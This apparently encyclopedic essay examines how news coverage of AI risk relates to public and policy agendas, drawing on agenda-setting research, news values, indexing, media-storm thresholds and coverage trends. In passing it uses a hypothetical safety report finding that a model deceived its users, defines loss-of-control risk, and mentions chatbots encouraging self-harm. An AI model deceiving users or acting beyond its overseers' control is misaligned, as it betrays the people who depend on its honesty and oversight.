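# News coverage of AI risk and the place of AI regulation on the public agenda

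## What does it mean for AI risk to be on the public agenda?

Risk from artificial intelligence (AI) includes possible harms ranging from fraud to human extinction. Most people have no direct experience of most of these harms and learn about them from the news. Researchers in political communication study this dependence using the idea of an agenda, a ranking of issues by the attention they get. They distinguish three agendas. The media agenda consists of the issues news outlets cover, ranked by how much space and prominence each one gets. The public agenda consists of the issues people name as important, which researchers usually measure with polls. The policy agenda consists of the issues legislators and officials are actively working on. Salience means how prominent an issue is, in the news or in people's minds.

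McCombs stresses in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* that "media agenda" is a descriptive term for the result of countless daily decisions by journalists and their supervisors, and does not imply that anyone planned that result.

### High on one agenda, low on another

In September 2026, AI ranked very differently on the three agendas in the United States. *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026), a post for the conservative media monitor NewsBusters, called AI the "consensus top story" and reported that the ABC and NBC evening newscasts led with its dangers on September 14. *BROADCAST BIAS* (Graham, 2026), a Fox News opinion column from the same week, also complained of doomsday warnings from the networks' best-known anchors. Both writers were attacking the coverage, so they are poor guides to its tone, but they had no obvious reason to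 misreport which story came first.

AI ranked low on the public agenda in September 2026. Every month the polling company Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). Respondents answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. In the September 2026 results of Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. The category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", got 1%, and it had not risen above 1% in any month since March.

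That 1% may understate concern about AI. Gallup's September poll began on the first of the month, so some people probably answered before the newscasts of the 14th. Gallup also has no separate category for AI, and a respondent who fears losing a job to a machine may well say "jobs" and be counted under unemployment (also at 1%). Still, other issues ranked highest in polls taken after the wave of coverage. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) describes a poll from early October. At the end of that month, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026) found a similar pattern across 107 countries and areas, where the top concerns were the economy, work, governance and safety.

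Legislators had been working on AI for months before the networks led with it. Lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI-related bills in their 2026 sessions, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for startups. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counted 109 AI laws and 28 data center laws that states had enacted by July 1. Colorado Legislative Council Staff, the legislature's research office, called the regulation of AI and information technology "a strong legislative priority" in its *Summary of 2026 Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2026). The bill and law counts show that legislators were working on AI, but without matching counts for issues such as schools or roads, they don't show where it ranked. Legislators can also work on an issue while thinking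 that voters care little about it. In an April survey of senior congressional staff for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% expected AI and data centers to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterm elections, while 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be.

Many Americans were concerned about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% held this view in an October poll by AP-NORC. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll of September 18–21. But these pollsters raised the subject of AI themselves, so they measured concern rather than salience, and only salience places an issue on the public agenda. Gallup's open question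 is a much harder test, because respondents have to think of AI unprompted and put it ahead of all the country's other problems. Someone can sincerely believe that AI is moving too fast and still answer that question by talking about the price of groceries.

### The Chapel Hill study

Agenda setting is the influence that the amount of news coverage has on which issues people think are important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think, but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) was the first empirical test of the idea, and it studied the 1968 US presidential election.

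They drew names at random from the voter rolls of five precincts in one town, Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They used a screening question to keep only people who had not yet definitely decided how to vote, reasoning that these people would be the most open to campaign information. Interviewers spoke with 100 people between September 18 and October 6. Each respondent named the two or three main things that the government should do something about, regardless of what politicians were saying at the time.

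Over nearly the same weeks, McCombs and Shaw collected the news these voters used. An earlier test had shown that almost all of the town's political news came from nine sources: four local and regional newspapers, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening newscasts of NBC and CBS. Coders sorted the news items and the voters' answers into the same 15 categories. They also split the news into "major" and "minor" items by length and position. On television, for example, a major item ran for at least 45 seconds or was one of the three lead stories.

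McCombs and Shaw compared the emphasis the news gave each of the five issues that stood out with the emphasis voters gave it. The issues were foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. The correlation was +.967 for major news items and +.979 for minor ones, on a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together in exact proportion.

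These correlations are very high, but their third decimal place deserves little weight. They are based on only five issues, and a high correlation can arise by chance more easily with five pairs of numbers than with fifty. The correlation also varied widely by outlet. For major items, it was .96 with the *New York Times*, .63 with CBS and only .30 with each of the two newsmagazines.

McCombs and Shaw ran a more persuasive test on the 45 respondents who leaned toward one candidate. In 18 of 24 comparisons, these voters' priorities were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about their own party. If they had mainly noticed news about their own side, their priorities should have matched the coverage of their preferred candidate best.

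McCombs and Shaw were clear that their correlations did not prove that the news caused voters' priorities. The same correlations would appear if editors had correctly guessed what their readers cared about and filled the paper accordingly, or if journalists and voters were reacting separately to the same events, such as the war in Vietnam. Both may also have been responding to the candidates, since news emphasis partly reflected what the candidates chose to talk about.

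McCombs and Shaw had answers to the first two worries. Hardly anyone in Chapel Hill could observe a presidential campaign directly, so voters had few ways of reacting to events except through the news. And five of the nine news sources were national and the other four came from outside the town, so their editors were unlikely to be tailoring coverage to Chapel Hill. The second answer is weaker than it looks, because Chapel Hill's voters may have shared the concerns of the larger audiences those editors had in mind. The strength of the first depends on the issue. People experience crime and rising prices directly, but not foreign policy or the more speculative risks of AI. If McCombs and Shaw are right, the news should matter most for issues that people don't experience directly.

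The study also compared voters as a group with the news as a whole, and did not check whether the people who read most about law and order were the ones who worried most about it. Ten years later, Shanto Iyengar and co-authors wrote in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* that the follow-up research had resulted in "considerable confusion", with disagreement about the direction of cause and even about whether anyone had demonstrated an effect. More correlations alone could not settle the matter, so researchers turned to experiments and to tracking over time. McCombs later counted more than 300 studies that had documented agenda setting, with most of their comparisons yielding correlations of +.50 or higher. He also notes that saturation coverage of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky famously did not set the public agenda, because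 most Americans thought the scandal irrelevant to how well Clinton governed.

### Framing

Agenda setting concerns how much attention an issue gets, while framing concerns which of its causes, harms or remedies stand out. The newscasts of September 14 illustrate the difference. According to Bonilla, ABC and NBC presented AI as a looming catastrophe, while CBS laid out the dispute and left viewers to judge. Bonilla's own post framed the press as helping the AI industry obtain regulation that would serve the industry's interests, and Graham likened fear of AI to panic over global warming. These four frames define the problem differently, but all of them added to the salience of AI, since even a column that mocks fear of AI draws attention to the subject.

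Scholars disagree about where agenda setting ends and framing begins. McCombs treats every issue as having attributes, some of which the news emphasizes and others it ignores, and counts the influence of that selection as a second level of agenda setting. In one case McCombs cites, the emphasis that Japanese newspapers gave to eight aspects of global environmental problems correlated at +.78 with how Tokyo residents thought about them. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, acknowledge that including this second level brings their field closer to the study of framing. For AI, it is useful to keep the two separate because the amount of coverage and its framing can change independently.

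### Which risks, and which rules

"AI risk" is a label for several issues that have little in common beyond the technology. Present harms are already happening, such as fraud with cloned voices, biased lending decisions, and chatbots that encourage self-harm. Misuse means that people deliberately use a capable system for destructive ends, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a weapon. Fraud is technically misuse too, but writers on AI tend to keep the word for harm on a larger scale. Job loss is a separate issue, with its own group of people who worry about it. In September, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of US workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year before. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who then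 cannot correct or stop them. Existential risk from AI is the most extreme of these issues. It is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

When reporters cover AI-related fraud or job losses, they can interview the people affected. Human extinction hasn't happened, so coverage of that risk has to rely on forecasts, laboratory tests and warnings from people who claim expertise.

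AI governance, the other half of the subject, consists of the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that constrain how AI is built and used. The state laws that Babwah Brennen surveys show the range. The most active area in 2026 was companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend. States enacted 14 laws on them, most of which require operators to warn users that the chatbot is not human and to address risks such as self-harm. At least six laws restricted health insurers' use of AI. The data center laws mostly concerned electricity bills, water, tax breaks and oversight of construction.

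Rules for frontier models, the most capable systems, were a small part of this activity. California and New York enacted laws in 2025 that require companies developing such models to have a safety framework, examine the gravest risks and report serious incidents to regulators. By July 2026 only one more state, Illinois, was close to following them, with a bill that added yearly third-party audits. Connecticut had enacted only whistleblower protections. Who should make the rules was also disputed, and an executive order of December 2025 set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court. AI was on the policy agenda in 2026, but mainly as a matter of chatbots, insurance and electricity, and few laws dealt with anything close to the fears on the September newscasts.

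### How researchers measure coverage

The media agenda has no equivalent of Gallup's question, so researchers have to construct a measure. Both the amount of coverage and its content matter. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which studies how coverage of AI risks varies by country and political leaning, discusses both the intensity and the framing of coverage as ways news shapes the debate.

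The simplest measure is a count of articles. *Framing Generative AI Governance in Online News* (Couaran, Pathania and Nair, 2026) draws on 1,116,091 articles from GDELT, a database that indexes online news around the world, covering the 44 months from November 2022 to June 2026. Each article had to match one of 34 terms for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) and show some sign of being about governance, such as a policy keyword. The weakness of any count is that it depends on choices like these. A report on a chatbot and a suicide could be left out if it didn't mention policy, and a different list of terms would have given a different total. Duplicates can also distort the count, since one wire story on fifty local websites can look like fifty decisions to cover AI.

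Dividing the count by all the articles that the same outlets published gives AI's share of the news, which is closer to the idea of a ranking and corrects for a database that grows over time. But the share also changes when the amount of other news changes. If an outlet runs 50 articles on AI in a month of 5,000, the share is 1%. If an election then pushes the monthly total to 6,250, the same 50 articles are 0.8%, and AI coverage seems to have fallen although the outlet covered it as much as before.

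Neither figure shows whether an article was a lead story or a short item on an inside page. Measures of prominence do, by recording position, length and headline size, as the Chapel Hill coders did. The main difficulty with these measures now is that they were designed for printed pages and scheduled broadcasts. Editors rearrange a website's front page through the day, and many readers arrive from a search engine or social feed without seeing it. An archive of article texts usually records neither the layout nor how readers arrived. In Chapel Hill, minor items tracked voters' priorities as closely as major ones did, which is some reassurance for studies that can't measure prominence.

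Researchers use content analysis to learn what articles are about. They sort a sample into defined categories, by hand or with software, and count the results. When people do the sorting, researchers usually check whether two of them put the same item in the same category. McCombs and Shaw reported a reliability above .90. A million articles are too many to sort by hand, so Couaran and colleagues used software to look for keywords belonging to six frames (innovation, risk and safety, regulation, rights and privacy, economic competition and labor, and misinformation). The software then tested whether the article's overall meaning, represented numerically, leaned toward the frame. Only 40.8% of the articles passed both tests for at least one frame.

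The main weakness of content analysis is that researchers choose the categories and the sample, and these choices can shape the results. Couaran and colleagues warn of this in their own data. They found the regulation frame in 16.6% of articles, but that figure is probably too high because they selected articles partly by the same policy vocabulary that defines the frame. Their "risk and safety" category combines existential concerns with every other kind of harm and threat, so a rise in it could occur without any increase in coverage of extinction.

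## How do newsrooms decide that an issue has traction?

In newsroom shorthand, an issue has "traction" when it seems to be holding people's attention and so deserves more stories. Editors have no agreed measure of traction and judge it story by story. Several people influence that judgment before a story reaches a front page or the top of a website.

### From a tip to the front page

The first of these people is usually a beat reporter, a journalist who covers one subject full time, such as technology or a state legislature. The tip may be a company announcement, a leaked document, a new study or a call from a campaigner. Cost is part of the reporter's decision whether to pursue it. *What is news?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2016), a study of British newspapers, discusses work by the media scholar Sigurd Allern, who proposed that expensive stories are less likely to become news and that hard-pressed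 journalists readily use a well-prepared press release. A new AI model typically comes with a press release, a demonstration video and a spokesperson, whereas an amendment to an AI bill is a few lines of legal text, and a reporter may need a day of phone calls to find out what it changes.

If the reporter thinks the tip is a story, an editor takes it to a news meeting, where the heads of the desks compare their stories and choose which will lead. Harcup and O'Neill cite research on Danish television journalists by Ida Schultz, who argued that some journalists' judgments prevail because of the position they hold. Luck also affects the choice, since a planned story may fall through in the afternoon and an editor then brings back one that colleagues had already rejected.

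Once a story is online, editors can see how many people open it. Harcup and O'Neill cite a study of the five largest newspapers in the Netherlands, which found that clicks affected which news was selected, and a US study of more than 300 editors that supported the same conclusion. Editors also watch their rivals and wire services such as Reuters and the Associated Press, which sell their stories to other outlets. A newspaper that subscribes can run one of these stories at almost no extra cost, and its editors know that competitors will probably run it.

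### News values

When researchers press journalists on why a particular story is news, a typical answer is "Because it just is!" Scholars have therefore tried to infer journalists' criteria from what newspapers publish. These criteria, called news values, are the properties of an event that make journalists select it, such as conflict, novelty and elite involvement.

Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge wrote the most influential early list of factors that make events news in 1965, as part of a study of foreign news in the Norwegian press. One factor, which they called frequency, is how well an event's timing fits the publication schedule. A factory explosion happens between one edition and the next, so a newspaper can report all of it at once, but there is no obvious day to report on a regulation that takes three years to write.

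*What is news? Galtung and Ruge revisited* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2001) tested Galtung and Ruge's list of news values against British newspapers and replaced it with ten new values. For the 2016 study, Harcup and O'Neill tested their own list on 711 stories that had led a news page in ten British dailies in November 2014. Both of them read and coded every story, and a story could have several values. Bad news was the most common, present in 442 stories (62%), followed by surprise in 345 (49%) and entertainment in 332 (47%). Powerful people or institutions appeared in 216 (30%), and good news in 137 (19%).

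The researchers then revised the list again, to fifteen values, and concluded that a story must generally satisfy "one and preferably more" of them. But their sample contained only stories that editors had chosen. The study can't rule out that 62% of the rejected stories were bad news too, in which case being bad news gave a story no advantage. It also can't fully separate how journalists select a story from how they write it up, since a reporter can describe almost any vote as a fight.

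### Three AI stories, rated

The fifteen values still help explain why some AI stories get covered more easily than others. Three invented examples are rated below from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong): a leading company releases a new model, independent testers publish a report that a model sometimes deceived its users, and a state legislative committee amends an AI bill to remove a yearly outside audit. The ratings are illustrative judgments and don't measure real coverage.

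| News value | Model release | Safety report | Committee amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad news | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Conflict | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Surprise | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Audio-visuals | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shareability | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Entertainment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drama | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow-up | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Power elite | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Magnitude | 1 | 1 | 1 |
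| Celebrity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Good news | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| News organization's agenda | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | **10** | **6** |

The amendment gets a point for exclusivity because there may be only one reporter in the committee room. It may also affect the public more than the other two, since it would remove a check on every company the bill covers. But potential impact counts only under magnitude, one of the fifteen values.

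Each value counts equally in the totals, and Harcup and O'Neill give no weights. Bad news was more than three times as common as good news in their sample, so weighting the values by how often they occur would probably narrow the gap between the model release and the safety report. Weighting wouldn't help the amendment, which scores zero on the three most common values.

Suppose the statehouse reporter obtains an email showing that a company's lobbyist drafted the amendment. Exclusivity and conflict each rise from 1 to 2, bad news rises from 0 to 1, and surprise rises from 0 to 2. The total becomes 11, higher than the safety report's, although the amendment's effect is the same. A reporter who wants a regulatory story on the front page therefore has more reason to look for the lobbyist's email than to explain the audit.

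### Two complaints about low prominence

In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A CNN media newsletter complained that news organizations had treated the statement as "just another headline", and that some major ones did not feature it on their homepages. It compared this with the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when newsrooms reported on the virus without conveying how serious it was. It suggested that journalists might struggle to accept that a science-fiction plot could come true.

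News values offer a more ordinary explanation. The statement was strong on bad news, magnitude and the power elite. But no outlet had it exclusively, it came with no striking pictures, and the only event was the signing. It wasn't much of a surprise either, because similar warnings had appeared in the preceding months, as the newsletter itself noted. The newsletter named none of the outlets it criticized and gave no count, so it is evidence of how the coverage looked to one media critic.

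In June 2026 Matt Clifford, a British technology investor who has advised the UK government on AI, remarked on how little prominence the BBC's homepage gave AI. This is one person's observation, and AI may have been higher up the page an hour earlier. Showing a pattern would require recording the page at fixed times for several weeks and comparing AI's position with that of other subjects.

### Taking cues from officials

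News values concern the event, but Bennett (1990) was more interested in whose opinions about it journalists report. *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* proposes that journalists "index" the range of views in the news to the range officials express in mainstream government debate. The views of officials with the power to affect the outcome count most. Later writers often include other elites. Indexing gives a reporter a quick rule that is easy to defend to an editor or an angry reader, since elected officials are supposed to represent the public.

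To test the idea, Bennett studied coverage of US aid to the contras, a rebel army fighting the left-wing government of Nicaragua. For about three years, most of the House of Representatives resisted President Reagan's requests for military aid. In 1986 the House reversed itself after a campaign that accused vulnerable members of being soft on communism. Polls showed that most Americans opposed the aid, so the reversal was a natural experiment. If journalists were following public opinion or their own convictions, critics of the aid should have kept appearing in the news after Congress gave in.

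Two coders reviewed summaries of 2,148 *New York Times* articles and editorials from January 1983 to October 1986. They found 889 opinions on the policy in the news articles. US government institutions and officials accounted for 604 of these, and Americans outside government for only 139, including 30 references to polls. After the opposition in Congress collapsed, opponents outside government almost disappeared from the paper, even though the *Times* had a reputation for liberal editorials and three of its regular columnists kept attacking the policy.

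This is good evidence about one newspaper and one foreign-policy dispute, but weaker evidence about AI, because Bennett expected journalists to quote a wider range of people on civil liberties and "pocketbook" economics, and much of the argument over AI is about jobs, children and electricity bills. The coding was also simple and counted a speech by the president the same as a statement from a local group.

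Bennett also describes a breakfast meeting with Tom Brokaw, then the anchor of NBC's evening news. Bennett pointed out that NBC had virtually stopped covering El Salvador once Congress agreed on a policy, although many of the problems there had not changed. Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do after Congress fell silent. A reporter covering AI could ask the same question about a bill that both parties support.

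### Competing for limited space

A story that has strong news values and involves quarreling officials can still lose to a bigger one. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) explains this competition with the public arenas model. An arena is a place, such as a newspaper or a legislature, where people compete to have something recognized as a public problem. Each arena has a limited "carrying capacity". A front page has room for only so many stories, and a committee has time for only so many hearings. Attention in one arena can increase attention in another, which makes a problem grow, but limited capacity and the need for constant drama restrain that growth.

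Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in *Celebrity status*, summarize Hilgartner and Bosk's hierarchy of problems competing for attention. A few problems reach celebrity status. A larger number get some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups work to keep them in public view. Most stay on the margins. On this account, a problem's position depends on what else is happening as well as on its importance. A safety report that leads a news website on a slow day may not make the front page in the week of a hurricane.

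Competition for attention rewards drama, so people who promote a problem keep redefining it, as Hilgartner and Bosk expected. Advocates of AI regulation can present it as a matter of jobs, then of teenagers' use of chatbots, then of human survival. Each new definition can bring the subject back into the news even if the law they want stays the same.

Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, had earlier described what happens to a problem that does break through. Downs called the pattern the issue-attention cycle, in which alarm over a problem rises suddenly and then fades while the problem remains. It has five stages:

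1. In the pre-problem stage, the problem exists and may alarm some experts, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event or series of events brings alarm, along with enthusiasm about solving the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realize that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices, often from those who benefit from the way things are.
4. Some people become discouraged, some feel threatened and some get bored, so interest declines, often as another issue enters its second stage.
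5. In the post-problem stage the issue gets occasional bursts of attention, and institutions created during the alarm often survive.

Downs didn't expect every problem to go through the cycle. Those that do tend to have three characteristics: most people don't suffer from them directly, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from the arrangements that cause them, and they are not, or are no longer, intrinsically exciting. The cycle is much easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. When coverage of an issue falls, an editor can't tell from the cycle whether the issue has entered the fourth stage or is about to return with the next event.

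### Why traction is partly circular

Editors look for signs of traction in other outlets, in what officials do and in their audience figures. Their own coverage affects all of these.

Suppose a large news site leads with the safety report. Many readers open the article, partly because it is the first thing they see. A wire service writes its own version, which dozens of newspapers run. A senator's staff notice, and the senator calls for an inquiry. That statement is a new story with an official source, and it also counts as a follow-up because the subject is already in the news. By the end of the week the editor can point to readers, rivals and a senator as proof that the issue has traction, although all of them were responding to coverage of a single report by one group of testers.

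Audience figures can mislead editors. Suppose 200,000 visitors see a headline at the top of a homepage and 4,000 open the story, while 20,000 see one further down and 1,000 open that story. The first story gets four times as many clicks, but only 2% of the people who saw its headline opened it, compared with 5% for the second. An editor who looks at total clicks will conclude that readers prefer the first story, when it got more clicks mainly because of where the editor put it.

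Journalists also take cues from each other. Bennett chose the *New York Times* for the contra study partly because other outlets took more cues from it than from any other organization, and Harcup and O'Neill cite research suggesting that British broadcasters followed newspapers' priorities during the 2015 election campaign. More recently, Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* quotes Charlie Warzel, a technology writer at *The Atlantic*, on a "swarming effect" among journalists, who feel that the whole world is discussing something "because your timeline is talking about it". In the same article, Marisa Porto, a journalism professor, complains that follow-up reporting is missing because reporters have often moved on to the next AI product by the time anyone could check whether the last one worked.

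A lack of coverage also reinforces itself. If no outlet gives the committee amendment a prominent place, few people read about it, no senator comments and no rival has to catch up. An editor can then take the silence as evidence that nobody is interested. This is a particular problem for regulation, because a single amendment seldom produces a dramatic event that would prompt coverage.

Traction also depends partly on things outside the press. Courts set trial dates and legislatures schedule votes without waiting for coverage, and audiences have their own preferences. Harcup and O'Neill looked at 25 of the British news stories that people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2014. Only three (12%) involved the power elite, compared with 30% of the newspapers' page leads. Readers were choosing from what journalists had published, but they didn't simply repeat the journalists' priorities.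 To identify signs of traction that are independent of coverage, an editor can ask whether they would exist if nobody had run the story. A hearing that a committee scheduled before the coverage would, unlike a senator's reply to an article.

### When coverage becomes a storm

At its most extreme, this feedback can contribute to a media storm, a sudden, large and sustained surge in coverage of one event or issue. *Two Faces of Media Attention* (Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave, 2014) made media storms measurable, using US and Belgian newspapers. *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) gives the three thresholds. Coverage of the topic must rise by at least 150% from the previous week, to at least two and a half times its earlier level, fill at least 20% of the front page, and last at least a week.

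The second study's data contain 31,034 front-page stories from the *New York Times* between 1996 and 2006, or about 54 a week. At that rate, a topic needs about 11 front-page stories in seven days, after a week with no more than four, to count as a storm. The researchers counted 112 storms, about ten a year, including those over Hurricane Katrina and the Columbine school shooting.

The 20% threshold applies to a rolling seven-day period. As Boydstun and colleagues explain in a note, a few very heavy days can keep a storm going through lighter ones, so average coverage over a whole storm can be below 20%. Walgrave and colleagues call the thresholds "somewhat arbitrary", and they affect which surges count as storms. If a newspaper ran 2, 3, 5, 8 and then 12 front-page stories on AI in successive weeks, AI would finish with more than a fifth of the front page. But coverage would never have risen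 by more than 67% in a week, so it would not count as a storm.

These thresholds describe the size and speed of a surge but not its cause. Some earlier researchers preferred the term "media hype", which they defined by a self-reinforcing process of news production. Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2023), in *When it Rains, it Pours*, discuss two mechanisms that may drive media storms: coverage of an event lowers the threshold for running further stories on it, and outlets copy one another. In their data on US news, a typical storm involved about 75 outlets and peaked within the first few days.

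UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* introduces a 2026 book in which Boydstun and three co-authors asked why some events set off media storms when very similar ones don't. They argue that a storm needs a highly newsworthy event, a political and cultural background that makes it resonate, and enough room in the news together with attention from people outside the media, such as politicians and activists. This explanation combines much of what the older theories treat separately. Storms are hard to predict because nobody controls all three conditions.

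### Where the theories disagree about AI

The theories predict the same thing about much AI news. Under any of them, a famous executive's warning should attract coverage if it comes on a slow news day while senators are arguing about AI, and the wave of coverage in September 2026 can't by itself show which theory is right. The useful cases for comparing the theories are those where their predictions differ.

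Suppose, for example, that both parties settle on a weak AI bill while researchers keep publishing alarming test results. Going by news values, the results should still get coverage because they are bad and surprising. If Bennett is right, agreement among officials should mean that critics who want a stronger bill largely disappear from the coverage. Both could happen at once, leaving readers with plenty of alarm about AI but hardly any debate about what the law should do.

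Coverage of AI risk during a war or a close election would test the public arenas model against a simple reading of news values. If the same kind of safety report gets much less space when another story dominates, its own properties can't explain the difference. CNN's 2023 complaint is hard to interpret because the newsletter didn't compare the statement with that day's other news. The statement may have been a weak story or may have faced strong competition.

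Downs's theory fits some AI risks better than others. Cloned-voice fraud fits the first two characteristics fairly well, since its victims are a minority and many people benefit from the technology behind it. Extinction fits the first one badly, since nobody has suffered from it yet and everyone would if it happened. The third characteristic is the most doubtful for AI as a whole. Downs thought interest declined once a problem stopped being exciting, but AI companies regularly release new models, some of which do startling things. If that continues, AI could stay in the news far longer than the cycle suggests, while attention to regulation still fades between events.

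The shape of a surge in coverage may also help distinguish between the theories. *From showers to hurricanes*, a study of two decades of US coverage, sorts media storms into "explosive outbursts", "slow boils" and "dominant plateaus". An outburst after a startling test result, before any official has spoken, would fit news values better than indexing. A slow boil that builds as legislators disagree over a bill would favor indexing. A researcher would need to know the order in which the event, the officials' statements and the coverage appeared, which monthly article totals are too coarse to show.

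## How much has the press covered AI risk, and when?

The longest record of AI coverage comes from a single newspaper, the *New York Times*. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) collected every article it published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million in all, and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph and judged whether it was about AI and which hopes or fears it expressed.

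AI's share of the newspaper's articles fell during the "AI winter" that began in 1987, when the field had promised more than it could deliver, and reached its low in 1995. A steep rise began in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear but note that the rise followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, on the long-term future of AI. Horvitz co-chaired the panel behind that meeting, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether it mattered.

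The share of AI articles that expressed worry about losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. But this trend is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, or about eight a year. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if just one of three workers saw it, and when they checked that rule on paragraphs about military AI, about a fifth of the mentions it counted were wrong. Reddit posts showed a similar rise between 2010 and 2015, which makes it less likely that the trend was peculiar to one newspaper.

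### Hawking, Musk and the peak of 2018

In 2014 a *Guardian* headline quoted Elon Musk calling AI "our biggest existential threat", and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. A 2015 *New York Times* article was still explaining why "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking" worried. Fast and Horvitz found that "doomsday", "driverless vehicles" and "start-ups" were among the *Times* keywords most closely tied to AI in those years.

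It is hard to say how much coverage the warnings produced, because the counts from those years cover AI as a whole. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews several studies that date a sharp rise in AI reporting to 2014–2016. But one, an Austrian study by Brantner and Saurwein, found that about 40% of mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came in 2018, well after Musk's and Hawking's warnings. Earlier research summarized in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) found that business and technology dominated AI coverage in five large American newspapers from 2009 to 2018. Product news probably drove more of the growth than the warnings did.

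Coverage then seems to have declined. Nguyen and Hekman, whose work both reviews discuss, followed the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* for 11 years and found that AI reporting fell after 2018. They suggested that the hype had peaked.

### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues compared AI coverage in the six months before and after that date on 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and the *Times of India*. The number of AI articles rose from 132 a month to 842. The paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold, but by these counts it was slightly more than sixfold.

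The share of those articles with language about danger also rose, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Multiplying each share by the monthly number of articles gives about 50 such articles a month before the launch and 377 after it, or about seven and a half times as many. Danger here includes fraud, crime and weapons, and only some of the coverage concerned catastrophe.

The true increase may have been smaller. Ryazanov and colleagues found their articles through Google, which may favor recent pages, and one of their search terms was "ChatGPT", which made later articles more likely to turn up. The increase also varied by outlet. Only about 1% of Fox News's AI articles came from the first six months, while BuzzFeed, which had covered AI more steadily, tripled its AI coverage.

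In March 2023, according to Goudarzi (2023), more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. On May 30, more than 350 people signed the one-sentence, 22-word statement on extinction. The letter's demand had a time limit, so reporters could check later whether it had been met. The statement demanded no particular law, which probably made it easier to sign and harder to follow up. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that the organizers "didn't want to push for a very large menu" of interventions.

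Journalists had different complaints about how the press handled the statement. In a CNN newsletter (2023), the writer called for far more urgency. A journalist writing in Fast Company Middle East complained of "credulous coverage", saying that no outlet had fully established how the statement came about and that signatories had gone on television unchallenged. Both complaints could be true, since a story can get little space and still be covered uncritically, but neither writer supported theirs with any counts of coverage.

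The GDELT data that Couaran and colleagues assembled give some support to CNN. Their monthly measure of the "risk and safety" frame was 0.38 in March 2023, 0.41 in April, 0.35 in May and 0.31 in June. The extinction statement came out on May 30, and the measure fell the next month. It then jumped to 1.63 in October, about four times its April level.

President Biden issued his executive order on AI at the end of that October, and Britain held an international AI safety summit on November 1 and 2. Bennett's indexing theory would predict a jump at that moment, since officials had taken up the subject. But software looking for words about safety may also have picked up the titles, because the order's included "safe" and the summit's included "safety". The data's governance filter may also have excluded reports that treated the extinction statement purely as a scientific warning.

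### Lower peaks from 2024 to mid-2026

Averaging the monthly values by year gives a rough picture of what happened next. The numbers have meaning only relative to one another.

| Period | Risk and safety, average | Highest month for risk and safety | Regulation, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.57 | 1.63 (October) | 1.10 |
| 2024 | 0.67 | 1.52 (January) | 0.96 |
| 2025 | 0.38 | 0.87 (June) | 0.85 |
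| January–June 2026 | 0.32 | 0.52 (March) | 0.67 |

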